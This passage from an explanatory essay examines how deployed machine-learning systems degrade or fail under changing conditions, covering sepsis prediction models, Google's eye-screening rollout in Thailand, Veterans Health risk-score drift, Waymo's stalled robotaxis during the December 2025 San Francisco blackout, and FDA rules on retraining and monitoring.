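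The second version also did well at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained it on about 250,000 local visits, then ran it for nearly six months without showing anyone the scores. Showing them could have affected the results, because doctors who see an alert may order more cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis that both studies used. The AUC was between 0.88 and 0.90 in academic, community and small critical-access hospitals, and the researchers detected no decline during the test.

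Epic's most obvious change was local training, but neither study isolates its effect, because all the sites trained the model locally and the second version is also a more flexible type of model. Local training makes the training distribution P more like the deployment distribution Q, which avoids the need to generalise to unfamiliar hospitals but doesn't make a model better at it.

The overall AUC overstates the model's performance on the patients who matter most. In Dutta and colleagues' data, 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted through that department, who accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases, the AUC was only 0.75. An equally good model can therefore have a higher AUC at a hospital with many short visits. This may explain part of the difference in AUC between MetroHealth, where the median stay was 0.2 days,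 and Michigan, where it was 0.9 days.

### Eye photographs too poor to grade

Google's network for detecting diabetic eye disease had done well on stored photographs before clinics in Thailand began using it. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed its use in 11 clinics in 2018 and 2019. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly, and in the first six months the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Patients whose images were rejected were supposed to be referred to a specialist, who might be far away. Slow internet connections also delayed results.

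The change in image quality was a covariate shift, but it didn't necessarily make the network less accurate on the images it graded. If the network graded 95% of those correctly, then with 21% of images rejected, only 75% of all images would get a correct result. A study that left out the rejected images would still report 95% accuracy.

Google changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed rejected photographs before referring anyone. A trial at nine Thai clinics ran from December 2018 to March 2020, overlapping with Beede and colleagues' observations. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in 2022 that the system had detected 91% of the cases of sight-threatening disease and correctly cleared 95% of the other patients. The network had remained accurate in Thailand, and the problems were mostly in taking the photographs and deciding what to do with bad ones.

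### How models age

Some models become less accurate over time even in the health system they were built for. In 2019 the US Veterans Health Administration deployed a risk score, trained on records from 2016, to identify patients likely to be hospitalised or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores of more than five million veterans a year. Between 2016 and 2020, precision in the high-risk group (the top 10% of scores) fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which they estimate added 18,288 false positives. They found no significant decline before the pandemic.

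The model still ranked patients about as well as before. In both years, the top 10% included about 48% of the patients who were hospitalised or died. But the share of all veterans with one of these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, which alone would reduce the precision to about 14.4%. Removing the inputs that had shifted most and retraining the model didn't help, which makes sense if the main cause was the lower rate of hospitalisation and death.

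Kopanitsa followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds. The table compares validation before deployment with performance after the first six months of use. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predicted risks are too extreme. At a slope of 0.7, predicted odds of 9 to 1 correspond to actual odds of about 4.7 to 1 if there is no overall bias.

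| Task | AUC before | AUC after | Calibration slope before | Calibration slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Predicting sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Supporting diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Predicting bad outcomes from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

For the first two systems, the slope had already dropped below 0.9 in the first six months, while the AUC had fallen by only 0.01, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have noticed the problem late.

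The decline in calibration was more closely associated with missing and delayed inputs than with changes in the patients. For example, after the workflow changed, recent vital signs or laboratory results were more often unavailable when the model made its prediction. The evidence is limited because it comes from one author and four anonymous systems at one organisation, and the association doesn't show that missing or delayed inputs caused the decline.

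Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated deploying four types of model on 32 data sets. They trained each model on a year of data and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date. The models got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and data set, at no typical speed. Some models' errors grew slowly, while one neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated abruptly, although a linear model stayed accurate on the same data.

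The 91% includes any degradation, so it doesn't mean that 91% of models became useless. The combinations are far from independent, because 26 of the 32 data sets are flight delays at US airports or prices of US stocks. A fixed model's expected error can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes, or if the first test data were still correlated with the training data. Vela and colleagues consider ageing a separate phenomenon that drift in the data can't fully explain, but it seems more likely that the data had changed in ways that were hard to see.

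### Hundreds of cars needing help at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. A car sometimes also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

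At a hearing in January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had causes other than the blackout, such as ordinary congestion. The backlog began at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

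*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city's count is probably too low, because its staff had more urgent work than recording incidents with taxis.

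The cars could handle a single dark traffic light, but in the power cut their requests for help were no longer independent. If each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others, an average of eight need it at once, and 20 remote workers are enough more than 99.9% of the time. If a power cut raises that probability to 10% for every car, about 80 need help at once. One such evening a year would hardly change the average demand, so the average is a poor guide to how many workers the company needs.

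Stalled cars can also block each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that clearing a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, though the rule that made cars wait for confirmation was part of the system's design. Waymo had introduced it early in its deployment, when its operation was smaller.

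Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This fix relies more on the cars' software, because humans check fewer of its decisions. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, joint exercises with the city, and data on where and how long cars stop. Waymo called the power cut a novel challenge, but the city replied that power cuts and earthquakes will certainly happen again.

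### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many that use machine learning. An update to an approved model can require a new application, which discourages retraining. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get specified changes approved in advance. The FDA's current guidance on these plans for devices with AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), companies must specify and validate the changes up front, then make them exactly as planned.

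These plans can speed up retraining, but they cover changes to the device, not changes in how a hospital orders blood tests or keeps records. Most manufacturers of devices with AI were also not using the plans, according to a study covering 2023 to 2025 reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

Rules for monitoring are less developed. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes draft guidance under which manufacturers could submit a plan for detecting changes in performance and looking for causes, such as a shift in the inputs. The FDA has also asked for advice on how to measure performance in use, because it believes tests on past data don't predict well how a device will behave in changing conditions, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. But Okunola, in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction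 Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, notes that neither US nor European regulators specify a method for detecting a decline in performance. The FDA's priorities for 2026 include new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance, but it has not yet released them, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about such devices before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). The paper creates no new requirements and has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

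Whether this is a good trade depends on how quickly monitoring finds a failure. For the outpatient system that Kopanitsa studied, confirmed diagnoses took two to eight weeks to arrive, so a monitor based on them would leave patients exposed to a failure for at least that long. Counts of missing inputs, rejected images and unanswered requests are available the same day.
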